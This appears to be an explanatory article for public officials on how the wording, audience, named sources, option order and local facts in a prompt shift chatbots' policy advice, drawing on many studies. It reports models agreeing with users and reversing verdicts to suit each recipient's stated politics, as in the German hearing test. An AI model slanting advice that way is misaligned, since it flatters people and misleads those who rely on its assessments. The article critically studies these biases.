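Models showed this bias towards the status quo well before the Waterloo study. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) reran a 1988 experiment about dividing a safety budget between cars and highways. The options included keeping the present split and moving 10% of the budget from one programme to the other. All the models favoured whichever split the question described as the present one, though GPT-4o, which the researchers added later, did so less than the others.

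Models may have picked up status quo bias from human writing. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), ChatGPT showed almost no loss aversion (the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains) when it had no research paper to rely on. When the researchers gave it a report of a human experiment, it adopted the bias the report described, and a study of fewer than 50 people influenced it about as much as one of more than 10,000. The experiments did not test status quo bias, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

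### When an existing policy deserves an advantage

It can be right to keep a policy that would not be worth introducing, because changing course costs money. Suppose it would cost €900,000 to turn the Market Street car park into a square, and the square would then earn €60,000 a year from market stalls. Turning a square into a car park would cost €500,000. If money is the only goal, the totals are:

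| Use of the site now | Years counted | Keep it | Change it to the other use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car park | 5 | €750,000 | −€600,000 |
| Square | 5 | €300,000 | €250,000 |
| Car park | 20 | €3 million | €300,000 |
| Square | 20 | €1.2 million | €2.5 million |

Over five years, the town should keep whichever it already has, the square or the car park. Over twenty years, the car park earns more even if the town has to pay to build it, so it would be a mistake to recommend keeping an existing square on financial grounds.

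There may also be evidence of how well an existing policy works. If a parking scheme has run for three years, the town can count the cars and ask the traders, whereas for a new scheme it has only a forecast. People may also have planned around the existing scheme, such as a shopkeeper who took a ten-year lease because of the parking. Wynes himself thinks it may be good for AI to favour the status quo on matters such as proven medical advice. But survival alone is weak evidence that a policy works, since some last only because nobody reviews them.

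The Waterloo scenarios kept the trade-off the same, but a model could reasonably have assumed that repealing a policy has costs of its own, so some of the 36-point gap may be sensible caution. Such caution is harder to defend in the turbine example if the pause needs only a change to the operating schedule, since the operator could start or end the pause at almost no cost.

Wynes suggests asking a chatbot to make the case for doing something new, which can bring out options that the first answer left out. The official should also ask for the case for the present policy. The official can then ask what the change would cost and what evidence shows that the present policy works. If the model can't answer either question, its advice to keep that policy deserves little weight.

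### What neutral prompts are good for

A neutral prompt is still usually the best way to begin, because it leaves out the official's own opinion. Models such as GPT-5.6 Terra tend to agree with the user, so an official who mentions a preference at the start may never find out what the model would have recommended without it.

Neutral prompts also make answers easier to compare. When two colleagues put the same neutral question to two models, or to the old and new versions of one model, any difference in the answers comes from the models or from chance. The wording could also explain the difference if one colleague asked about "wasted space in the town centre" and the other about "parking for local shops".

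The answer to a neutral prompt also shows the model's default priorities. An official who starts by asking which use would create the most homes will get an answer about homes, and won't learn that the model tends to prioritize visitors. The model may apply the same priority later, whenever a prompt leaves room for it.

However, neutral wording does not make the advice impartial, because the model still chooses the goal. If a council paper recommended a square on the grounds that "we asked a neutral question", it would present that choice as a finding about the site.

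### Making the goals explicit

Helming and Marsh's fictional officials list the affected groups and their interests before they open the chatbot. They ask the general question, then repeat it with each interest stated in turn. They mark anything they add to their list afterwards, so that a colleague can see what came from the model. The same method works for the car park.

The official first lists shopkeepers, visitors, nearby families without gardens, people waiting for low-rent homes, and drivers who cannot walk far. The first prompt is, "Our town owns a 100-space car park on Market Street that earns €150,000 a year. What is the best use of the site?" Suppose the model replies that the town should create a public square, because it would bring people into the centre and support local businesses in the long run. The official writes down what that answer assumes:

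- "Best" means a busier centre.
- Visitors and shopkeepers count most, and three of the five groups on the list do not appear.
- The benefits come "in the long run", with no number of years.
- The lost parking income does not count as a cost.
- The only alternative to a car park is a square.

The official then asks colleagues for figures on three options: keeping the car park, building the square, and selling the site to the housing association for 50 low-rent homes. The official includes those figures in every prompt and asks the model to rank all three options under one goal at a time, starting a new conversation for each goal.

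| Goal stated in the prompt | Option the figures favour |
|---|---|
| Most money for the town over 5 years | Selling, for €1.2 million |
| Most money for the town over 20 years | Keeping the car park, for €3 million |
| Most low-rent homes | Selling |
| Most outdoor space for nearby families | The square |
| Easiest access for drivers who cannot walk far | Keeping the car park |

The figures already point to an answer in each row, so the official can check the model against them. If the model still recommends the square when the goal is money over 20 years, it has made an arithmetic mistake or gone back to its original goal. The official should also be wary of an option that comes first under almost every goal. The option may be strong, but the model may be repeating its default.

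The table alone is not enough to choose between the goals. Someone with the authority to choose has to say which comes first and how much of the others the town will give up for it. If the council puts homes first, within limits, the official can ask, "Which of these options provides the most low-rent homes, if the site must keep ten parking bays for disabled drivers and the town can give up at most €2 million over 20 years compared with keeping the car park? Say if none of them meets these conditions, and list anything else you had to assume."

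Selling the site would give up €1.8 million over that period and the square would give up €2.7 million, so the sale is the only way to get homes within the financial limit. The town's planners would need to say whether ten bays would fit beside 50 homes, and the housing association whether it would still pay €1.2 million if it had to provide them. A good answer would list both as assumptions. If the model's answer doesn't, the official should add them before the council sees the recommendation.

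## How wording, audience and named sources change the recommendation

If one official asks which use of the Market Street car park would provide the most low-rent homes and another asks which would earn the most over 20 years, they should get different answers because their goals differ. But suppose both want homes, and one says the briefing is for a conservative councillor while the other says it is for a socialist one. Or suppose one writes that the sale has an 80% chance of going through and the other writes that it has a 20% chance of falling through. In both of these cases, the facts, options and goal are the same and only the framing differs.

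Researchers have varied the audience, the named source of an argument, the wording and the order of the options while keeping the substance fixed or nearly so. The models' advice stayed the same in some of these experiments and reversed in a few.

### The audience for the advice

Some government guidance encourages officials to tell a chatbot who the work is for, such as a particular minister. Marsh describes a test of the effect this can have. A fictional policy analyst, preparing for a German parliamentary hearing on AI regulation, asks the model to draft a separate reply to each of two politicians' offices that have emailed for help with their testimony. One is the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD, and the other is that of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. Each reply must say whether the evidence better supports strong regulation (A) or the case against it (B), and with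 how much confidence.

The model's reply to Esken's office was that A was better supported, and its reply to Merz's office was that B was, both with medium confidence. Both emails included a request for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainties, a common precaution that did not prevent the reversal. If both offices had used the replies, the committee would have heard opposite accounts of the same research.

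The test does not show that the party names caused this. Esken's office said it supported strong regulation and feared that large companies would entrench their power. Merz's office said it feared compliance costs and barriers to entry. Many models follow the views a user states, so these worries could have reversed the verdict even without the names. The analyst had also asked the model to be "maximally helpful to this recipient" and to pick A or B, which left it no option to call the evidence mixed. To separate the causes, the researchers would need to send four emails, pairing each set of worries with each name.

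Marsh reports that similar changes had no effect in other cases, and that the chatbot sometimes recognised that the request presumed an answer. The tests were small and unsystematic, so they show that a reversal can happen but not how often.

The advice can also depend on which country receives it. In the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, two models recommended escalation more often to France and the United Kingdom than to the other countries in the comparison. This is harder to judge than the German case, because countries differ in ways that are relevant to the advice. France and the United Kingdom, for example, have nuclear weapons, unlike most countries. An adviser could have good reasons to treat them differently, but the advice should include those reasons so that someone can check them.

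*Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the political neutrality of 11 models shifted with the language of the prompt, which officials may not think of as a choice. Two officials in a bilingual city could therefore get differently slanted briefings by asking the same question in different languages.

### The name on an argument

Marsh's other main example is an argument for nuclear power in Switzerland, on the grounds that the climate requires every available zero-carbon technology and that France's nuclear-heavy grid shows what is possible. A model rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt credited it to the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, a university research institute, and at 0.58 when the prompt credited the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation. The foundation opposes nuclear power, and the model called its supposed change of position "highly implausible".

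The full record is in a paper by Marsh's co-researcher, Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*. Loi ran 26 automated tests on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. In a typical test, another model presented a short policy argument with no source, asked for a rating, and then presented the same text under six different names in the same conversation. The Swiss nuclear conversation produced these ratings:

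| Named source | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| "Policy researchers" | 0.72 |
| Balthasar Glättli, Green politician | 0.65 |
| Swiss Energy Foundation | 0.58 |
| Karin Keller-Sutter, government minister from the liberal FDP | 0.70 |
| Avenir Suisse, think tank | 0.75 |
| KOF Swiss Economic Institute | 0.78 |

Compared with giving no source, naming the foundation lowered the rating by 0.14 and naming KOF raised it by 0.06. The model could see its earlier ratings as it gave each new one, so the effect of the names can't be separated from the effects of their order and the contrast between them. The rating stayed the same in eight of the 26 tests, including two that used the same nuclear argument with German names. The largest spread was 0.43, for an argument about AI and national security. Claude Sonnet 4 rated it 0.78 when it was attributed to Germany's federal cybersecurity office and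 0.35 when it was attributed to the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers.

One test suggests that ratings vary much more when the model can see its earlier answers. Loi's automated tester removed those answers before each request, and the ratings for an argument about AI regulation stayed between 0.72 and 0.75. In two ordinary conversations about the same argument, they varied by 0.25 and 0.30. The comparison is imperfect because each message in the first test also repeated the version with no source. Still, most officials ask about a document once, naming one source, so the long conversations may exaggerate the effect they would see.

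Loi's follow-up study, *The Argument and the Letterhead*, avoids this problem by using a separate request for every rating. Loi registered the plan in advance and collected 2,976 ratings from five chat models and one specialised evaluator. The six texts were three pairs of opposing arguments on US AI policy, Swiss nuclear power and Germany's debt brake (the constitutional limit on government borrowing).

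The design rests on a simple comparison. If a model just trusts one organisation more than another, the gap between the two names will be the same whatever the text. If one text is better written, its ratings will rise under both names. A gap that changes from one text to the other must come from the combination of name and content. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol produced the clearest example, with the anti-war group CODEPINK and the student group College Republicans:

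| Argument | Under CODEPINK | Under College Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a focus on national security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| For a focus on civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | 0.021 |

The difference between the gaps is −0.280 − 0.021 = −0.301, or almost a third of the scale. The argument CODEPINK would be expected to make got about the same rating whether it was attributed to CODEPINK or College Republicans, but the argument CODEPINK would be unlikely to make got a much lower rating under CODEPINK's name. The study had no ratings without a named source, so it cannot show whether the model lowered its ratings for CODEPINK or raised them for College Republicans.

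GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each had a difference of more than 0.05 in at least one German and one Swiss comparison, while GPT-4o stayed below 0.05 throughout. But newer models are not always more sensitive, so an office can't infer from a model's age how a named source will affect its answers. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) kept a view on a moral question fixed and changed who the prompt said held it. This shifted GPT-4o's judgements strongly and those of five newer models much less.

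Marsh calls the lower ratings for unexpected sources "coherence bias", and points out that many people would instead conclude that an argument must be good if it has persuaded an opponent of nuclear power. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned both ways. It lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the debt brake from 0.65 to 0.60 under Esken's name, because the position did not fit her party. It raised its rating of an argument for reforming the debt brake from 0.65 to 0.75 under Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known for strict budgets, because his change of mind suggested that the need was severe. Each reason sounds sensible alone, but the model gave no rule for when a surprising source should strengthen an argument and when it should weaken it. Surprise also can't explain every gap, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated two German groups differently even though Loi had placed them on the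 same side of the debt brake debate.

The effect can be far larger when the source's nationality seems to determine what the source would say. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, collected 192,000 assessments of 4,800 statements from four models. The models agreed less with statements credited to "a person from China", and DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell most. Loi recounts that agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%. The explanation given was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government, which concerns whether the person would make the statement, not whether it is right.

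### Gains and losses

The same odds can be described as a 60% chance that a bus trial meets its target or a 40% chance that it misses. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice of wording matters. They used 240 scenarios about personal decisions, such as whether to have a treatment, make an investment, accept a job or pursue a consumer claim. Each scenario gave a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success and appeared in gain, loss and neutral versions. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to each version in a separate request.

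The answer changed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" with gain wording to "no" with loss wording, and another 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". When loss wording changed the answer, it therefore usually moved it one step towards "no".

GPT-4o-mini changed its answer most often, in 63.3% of cases, compared with 33.4% for GPT-5 and about 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL. The models also scored the risk of each action from 1 to 5. Loss wording raised that score by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%. Three raters who did not know which wording had prompted each reply also rated the replies to loss wording as more negative about risk, at 3.51 against 3.24 out of 5.

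These percentages may not carry over to policy, where a plan has many possible outcomes and different people gain and lose. The direction of the effect is still a reason for care. If a council treats "uncertain" as permission to run a pilot and "no" as a reason to drop it, a one-step shift between those answers is enough to decide whether the pilot goes ahead.

When Zhang and colleagues put the probabilities into one standard form before the model answered, the share of changed answers fell from 34.2% to 6.7% in a smaller test with three models. An office can do much the same with little effort by agreeing on one way to write probabilities in all its briefings, so that the advice does not depend on whether a consultant writes "success rate" or "failure rate".

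### Questions that invite a yes or a no

A yes-or-no question can reverse a model's recommendation. Psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared four models from 2024 with 285 people in the United States on 13 moral dilemmas, according to PsyPost. They found that the models showed omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, and a preference for the word "no".

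Asking about the same decision in two ways can tell these habits apart. Suppose a city bans supervised consumption sites:

| Question | What "no" would do | Adviser who prefers inaction | Adviser who prefers "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the city lift the ban? | Keep the ban | No | No |
| Should the city keep the ban? | Lift the ban | Yes | No |

An adviser can be asked whether to keep a ban or whether to lift it. One who prefers inaction recommends keeping the ban in both cases, but one who prefers to answer "no" recommends lifting it in reply to the first question and keeping it in reply to the second. For the second adviser, whoever words the question determines the recommendation.

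The psychologists then put logically equivalent rewordings of the dilemmas to the models and 474 new participants. The models showed both tendencies again, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The same happened with everyday dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to help a roommate. Omission bias also appeared in a policy-related dilemma about legalising a controversial practice that would benefit public health, where the models were more likely than people to leave the law unchanged. The models in the Waterloo study similarly favoured plans already in place.

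These habits may come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both, but the version without that training did not, and nor did one trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier concludes that people's ratings of a model's replies are not enough to detect such biases. That makes sense, because a rater who sees only one version of a question cannot tell that the other would have produced the opposite advice. The four models are now old, and newer ones may be less biased towards "no". With any model, an official can avoid the problem by asking "Should the city keep the ban or lift it?"

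### The order of the options

Naming both options avoids the tendency to answer "no", but the questioner must then choose which option to put first. Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, studied this with 19 dilemmas on which reasonable people, and whole countries, disagree. For example, Germany has closed its nuclear power stations while France still runs them, and New Zealand regulates sex work while Sweden prosecutes the buyers. Nikolaev chose issues that often divide people within the same political camp, so a model could not answer from a general left or right leaning.

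The models placed themselves on a five-point scale between two positions, and the questions presented the positions in both orders. If 1 means full support for the first position and 5 full support for the second, a model that answers 2 should answer 4 when the positions swap places. The models were often inconsistent across the two orders, yet they rarely declared themselves neutral. On issues where they took clear stances, different models agreed closely.

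An official who asks once would see a definite answer whether it reflects a stance that many models share or little more than the layout of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the option labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements were invalid because the layout had influenced the results.

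The largest set of policy choices comes from Chile. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Large language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, gave models the profiles of 1,991 Chilean adults and had them choose one proposal from each of the 20 pairs of policy proposals that each person had faced. They repeated the test with 843 people in France and 434 in Brazil. The models play citizens and do not advise anyone, but they face the same kind of choice as an adviser comparing two policies.

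Swapping the order of the two proposals changed 12.3% to 31.2% of the choices, depending on the model, country and prompt. If the models had chosen at random, about half would have changed. In the French and Brazilian tests, Gemma and Qwen tended to pick the proposal presented first, and Ministral the one presented second. An office that used Ministral alongside Gemma or Qwen could therefore get conflicting recommendations only because of the order of the proposals.

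### Political cues

The profiles in the Chilean study gave each person's position on the left-right scale only as a number. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia told one model, Qwen3-32B, that the ends of the scale meant extreme left and extreme right, 28.1% of its choices changed in Chile, 22.4% in Brazil and 20.5% in France.

Much of that change brought Qwen's Chilean answers closer to the real left-right divide over the proposals. With the bare number, the divide in Qwen's answers ran opposite to the real one (a correlation of −0.44 in the original order). With the labels, the correlation rose to 0.41. Qwen had apparently interpreted the number backwards, whereas a person given an unlabelled scale might have asked which end was which.

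But matching the broad political pattern did little to help Qwen match individuals' choices. Across the two orders, its agreement with the real person rose by only 3 to 4 percentage points. In the French data, where the person's actual choice always came first in the original order, the labels raised agreement by 12.1 points. When the researchers swapped the proposals, the labels lowered it by 6.0 points. We would expect this if the labels had also strengthened Qwen's preference for whichever proposal came first. A department that always lists its favoured option first could likewise get agreement that partly reflects the order.

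A person's party or position on a political scale is a poor guide to what they want. In Chile, the models matched the choices of the person they were playing only 51–57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. An official who writes "our council leans left" is likewise relying on the model to infer how the council ranks homes against parking.

### When the advice should change

A model's advice has to depend somewhat on the prompt, or there would be no point in giving the model any information. A difference in advice between two versions of a request is easier to justify if a careful adviser who knew both versions would have a reason to treat them differently.

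| What changes | What should change in the answer | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The goal, from most homes to most income | The recommendation | The facts about each option |
| A fact, such as a new legal limit | The options that are possible, and perhaps the recommendation | The ranking of goals |
| The reader, from an SPD office to a CDU office | The emphasis, tone and questions to prepare for | Which position the evidence supports |
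| The name on an argument | Trust in claims that nobody can check | The assessment of logic and of evidence that is open to inspection |
| "60% succeed" to "40% fail", or the order of the options | Nothing of substance | The recommendation |

The row on named sources is the most disputed. Loi argues against the simple rule that models should ignore names altogether, which Claude Sonnet 4 stated at the end of some of Loi's tests. A proof is equally good whoever wrote it, but policy staff mostly read testimony, which they have to take partly on trust. If a bus operator says that its depot has no room for new vehicles, it matters that the operator runs the depot and also that it may want a subsidy. An admission that harms the speaker can deserve extra weight, but only if the speaker really made it and is really harmed by it.

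Loi proposes keeping three judgements separate: how good the reasoning and evidence are, how credible the source is on the subject, and whether the source plausibly said it. GPT-6 Sol's written evaluation included a doubt about whether CODEPINK had made the national-security argument. The doubt was reasonable and would have been useful as a warning, but it also lowered the argument's score, which was a problem because the wording was the same under either name.

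An official comparing consultation submissions can judge the arguments separately from their sources by removing the names and asking the model to assess each argument. In a new request, the official can name the writers and ask which claims depend on trusting them. If the model rates a union's estimate of job losses as weaker once the union is named, the reply should identify what the union could not know or might exaggerate.

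Bias is harder to tell apart from useful tailoring when the reader's name implies a goal. An SPD office may well care more about market power than a CDU office does, so a model that gives them different recommendations may be serving each office's goals. But it has inferred those goals from the party name. If each office states its goals, the model doesn't have to infer them, and any remaining difference between the recommendations is easier to recognise as bias.

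Even if a model's advice stopped changing for improper reasons, it would not necessarily be good. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the options changed a model's verdict in 14.3% of difficult moral scenarios. Extra training in moral argument made the model more decisive and reduced this to 6.6%. Yet the trained model sided with the narrator, whichever side of the conflict was telling the story, about as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%). Its accuracy on a test about the morals of fables, which has right answers, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

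### Whether people do any better

Defenders of models can reply that framing also affects people. Psychologists discovered the effect of gain and loss wording in people decades before anyone tested it on a chatbot. Loi also cites a 2018 experiment in which Democrats and Republicans agreed more with harmless sayings when these were attributed to a politician from their own party. A council that gave up models because of framing would go back to human advisers with the same weakness.

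Whether framing sways models more than people depends on the kind of framing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested both and found that yes-or-no wording changed people's answers much less than models'. People also showed some omission bias, but the models showed more. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found the opposite for named sources. About 500 people judged the reasoning in comments on news stories, and labels saying who had written a comment biased their judgements more than models'. Those comments contained errors of logic, which are easier to judge without knowing the source than a claim about nuclear power is.

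The other experiments do not answer the question. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people rated the models' replies but did not make the decisions themselves. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia had data on people's real choices but did not test how many of those choices would change if the proposals swapped places. Loi tested only models.

Even where a model is as easily swayed as a person, the official can test the model's consistency more easily. The official can submit the union's text under the union's name in one conversation and under an employer's name in another, then compare the answers. The model normally has no record of the first conversation, whereas a colleague who had already judged the submission would recognise it.

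## Supplying local knowledge

An official can word a question about the Market Street car park evenly, name both options, leave out the councillor's party and still get bad advice, because the model has no information about the covenant that forbids building on the site. How much an official needs to supply depends on what information the model already has about the place and how it uses the local facts it is given.

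### What models know about a place

Models know much less about ordinary places than their fluent answers suggest. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025, counting two versions with web search separately, on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. Of these questions, 6,120 came from the census and other official data, 4,662 from local news and 4,000 from local forums on Reddit.

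Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search had the best score on questions answered in words, 56.8%, but no model scored above 15.5% on questions answered with a number. A number had to be within 2% of the true figure, so for a county with a median household income of $60,000, the answer had to be between $58,800 and $61,200. That is a strict standard, but a finance officer would want at least that much accuracy, and most of the models gave no sign that they lacked it. GPT-4o declined to answer about 60% of the number questions, while the newer GPT-4.1 answered all of them and got 6.2% right. An official who needs a county's income or population should look it up and put it in the prompt.

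On the questions answered in words, web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5% to 56.8% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 47.0% to 35.6%. The 13.6-point gain for Gemini that the study's summary attributes to search is the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. GPT-4.1 declined more questions when it could search, which explains part of its drop. Search tools have changed since then, so the scores are a poor guide to today's products, but they do show that a model with web access can still miss information in a county newsletter.

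Whether models do better on urban or rural areas can depend on where the questions come from. *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested models on more than 12,000 questions from the same three kinds of source. The models did worse on rural areas when the questions came from local news, and worse on dense urban areas when they came from social media, with its slang and crowded conversations. They handled concrete, physical questions better than questions about relationships and shared understanding. A model might therefore describe a market square accurately but fail to identify which of two traders' associations the stallholders trust.

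### Rules from the wrong place

When a question does not name a country, the model has to assume one, and the language of the question affects which one it assumes. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts on subjects such as "Legal protections against discrimination". They ran each prompt in English and Chinese under three sets of standing instructions, which produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual reader then recorded which country's rules each answer assumed.

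All seven models leaned towards American rules when answering in English and Chinese rules when answering in Chinese. With no added instructions, about 24% of the English answers assumed the United States, and most of the rest compared several countries or stayed general. When the instructions told the models to give only one answer, the American share rose to 74.5%. The share of Chinese-language answers that assumed China rose only from about 51% to 53.3%. An office that tells its chatbot always to give one clear recommendation may therefore make it more likely to apply another country's law.

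None of these answers was strictly wrong, because the prompts named no country. But such answers could mislead someone whose country isn't the one assumed from the language of the question, such as an official in Dublin who asks in English about unemployment insurance. In Chinese, at most 1.1% of answers in any group of models and any condition assumed a single country other than China or the United States, so an official in Singapore who asked in Chinese without naming a country would almost never have received Singapore's rules.

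Models also give American answers to questions asked in other languages. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers vary by country, such as the emergency number or the legal drinking age. In the 11 languages other than English, the US answer appeared in 50% of responses, compared with the 26% expected from coincidence alone. Many of these responses gave the US answer alongside the correct local one, which does little harm. In 6.5% of responses, however, the US answer replaced the local one. One model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date of the US Constitution.

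Similar confusion may occur between levels of government in one country, although the evidence is commentary, not research. In Route Fifty's *When AI explains local government, authority gets blurred*, David Rau, who works on public-sector communication, describes AI summaries that credit state agencies with decisions made by counties, or a mayor's office with rules from the health department. The summaries may also repeat guidance that a local office has since updated. Rau gives no figures or named cases, so it is unclear how often this happens. Such errors are still worth guarding against when the advice depends on legal powers, as it does with a congestion charge.

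### Naming the place

The simplest precaution is to name the city, county and country in every prompt. Adding two sentences about Johannesburg also seemed to bring models' answers a little closer to the local expert's. But models still made some mistakes when Mor-Lan and colleagues named the country in each question. Among models that were right more than 70% of the time, American answers tended to make up a larger share of the more accurate models' errors. Such errors are hard to notice because the answer describes a real rule that applies somewhere else.

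A place name in the answer is also poor evidence that the model took the place into account. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, told five models which country the user was in and then made unrelated requests. One model, asked for a metaphor about time, replied that "Time is a tide in Kiribati". Llama 3.1-8B mentioned the user's country in up to 31.7% of its answers, compared with 0.04% when the prompt gave no location. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share was between 3.8% and 16.0%, depending on where in the prompt the country appeared.

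An official can check whether advice is specific to a town by crossing out the town's name wherever it appears. If the rest would suit any town of the same size, the model has probably just added the name to general advice.

### Local data in a simulated referendum

The most detailed test of adding local facts to a policy question concerns public transport. Yan, Dai and Nie (2025), in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, had models act as voters in referendums in Chicago and Houston. The voters chose among 27 packages, which combined three bus fares ($0.75, $1.25 or $1.75), three rates of sales tax for public transport (0.5%, 1% or 1.5%) and three fees for each car trip (nothing, $0.50 or $1). The Chicago vote worked like this:

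1. A conventional transport model, which is a set of equations and not a language model, calculated travel times and trip costs under each package. In these equations, more money pays for better buses, some drivers switch to them, and traffic speeds up.
2. A language model represented each of Chicago's 77 community areas in turn. The prompt gave it the travel times and costs, and told it to consider residents' disposable income, the money they would have left for non-essentials, and how easily they could reach work, shops and healthcare.
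3. Each simulated voter ranked five packages. The count eliminated the package with the fewest first choices and passed its votes to the next choice, until one package had a majority.
4. The researchers repeated the vote ten times.

The study compared three kinds of voter. The first knew only which area it represented. The second also received local data, such as household spending, incomes and reliance on public transport. The third represented an average resident of Chicago. The table shows the winning packages and the average of the voters' first choices.

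| Simulated voters | Sales tax | Fare | Driver fee | Winning packages in ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Chicago, no added data | 0.98% | $0.78 | $0.51 | 1% tax, $0.75 fare, $0.50 fee (10) |
| GPT-4o, Chicago, local data | 1.00% | $0.77 | $0.72 | The same (8), or with a $1 fee (2) |
| GPT-4o, average Chicagoan | 1.00% | $0.75 | $0.60 | The same (8), or with a $1 fee (2) |
| Claude 3.5, Chicago, no added data | 0.80% | $0.95 | $0.55 | 0.5% tax, $0.75 fare, $0.50 fee (6), or with a 1% tax (4) |
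| Claude 3.5, Chicago, local data | 0.78% | $0.99 | $0.58 | 0.5% tax, $0.75 fare, $0.50 fee (8), or with a $1.25 fare (2) |
| GPT-4o, Houston, no added data | 0.64% | $0.79 | $0.90 | 0.5% tax, $0.75 fare, $1 fee (10) |

GPT-4o's voters preferred a driver fee of $0.72 with local data, up from $0.51 without it. This is an increase of about 41%, although the study's text reports 50%. The fee preferred by Claude's voters changed by only three cents. In the earlier experiment with national budgets, however, Claude changed its priorities most between Spain and Germany, so neither model is consistently more responsive to local facts.

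There is some evidence that GPT-4o used the facts in the data. With the data, its support for driver fees rose more in areas where more people commute by public transport, as we would expect if it had considered who would pay. But the average Chicagoan, who received no neighbourhood data, also preferred a higher fee, $0.60, than the first group and produced the same winners as the voters with local data. Changing the role alone had moved the fee by nine cents. Yan and colleagues did not test adding a similar amount of irrelevant text, so we can't tell how much of the 21-cent rise came from the facts and how much from a longer, different prompt.

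The Houston result is also hard to interpret. GPT-4o's voters there preferred a lower tax and a higher driver fee than those in Chicago, which Yan and colleagues take as a hint that the model is somewhat aware of local politics. The lower tax fits that reading, but the higher fee fits it less well, because public transport carries only about 4% of trips in Houston, compared with about 30% in Chicago, so nearly everyone would have to pay the fee. The prompts also included travel times and costs calculated for each city, which could explain the difference without any political awareness. Only the Chicago runs show the effect of the extra local data, because Yan and colleagues never gave it to the Houston voters.

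### Why simulated residents are not public opinion

Nobody compared these votes with the views of people in Chicago or Houston, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how well they match real preferences. The shift from $0.51 to $0.72 shows that local data can change a model's answer, but not that the new answer is closer to what residents want.

The 77 voters were one model answering 77 times. Each voter represented a whole area, so a landlord and a tenant on the same street could not disagree, and an area with few residents had the same vote as a crowded one. The researchers had set the randomness to its minimum, so ten wins out of ten are evidence of a consistent program rather than broad support. The prompt also limited what the voters considered. It did not mention trust, but real residents might reject a driver fee because they don't trust the transport agency to spend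 the money well.

There is little reason to assume that the match would be good, since models that simulated real Chilean adults matched those people's choices little better than guessing would. A transport team could still use simulated residents to draft survey questions or anticipate objections at a public meeting. It should not write "residents of the South Side prefer a $1 fee" in a council paper when no resident has expressed that preference.

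### Which sources a search brings in

Yan and colleagues chose the local data themselves, but when a model searches the web, the official doesn't choose the facts and may not notice who published them. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, studied this during Japan's February 2026 general election. They invented 36,300 voters and asked five models (two were versions of Grok with different search tools) to search for current information and recommend one of 11 parties. Most of the voters stated an opinion on one of 12 issues.

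The models very often recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning opinions. Opposing a constitutional amendment raised the chance of that recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Policy alone does not explain this, because whenever the party took a left-leaning position on an issue, at least one other party shared it.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the sources the models could read. The Japanese Communist Party's website and newspaper, Akahata, are open to everyone, while major Japanese newspapers restrict access by AI companies' software. Party websites, mainly the Communist Party's, were the most common type of source in 42.2% of GPT-5 Mini's answers. When the researchers asked models to sort websites into news and public relations, the models often labelled Akahata as news media. The mistake is understandable, since Akahata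 has a masthead, editorials and news reports like other newspapers.

However, the study's follow-up tests weaken this explanation. When Miyazaki and Hall turned web search off, the pull towards the party became much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but persisted in other models. Left-leaning opinions raised GPT-5.4's recommendations of the party by 56 points with search and 60 without, and Claude Opus 4.6's by 43 and 42. Grok with web search only relied mainly on national newspapers in 48% of its answers, more than GPT-5 Mini did, yet it showed a stronger pull towards the party on the constitution than GPT-5 Mini. Letting Grok also search the social network X changed no party's share by more than two points.

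Retrieval is therefore at most part of the cause. The models may also have learned from the same open pages during training, in which case turning off search would not remove the pages' influence. The more certain lesson for officials is that a search can return a lot of material from one interested party and present it as reporting. Checking the links helps when an answer includes them, but Gemini 2.5 Flash included links in only 0.1% of its answers.

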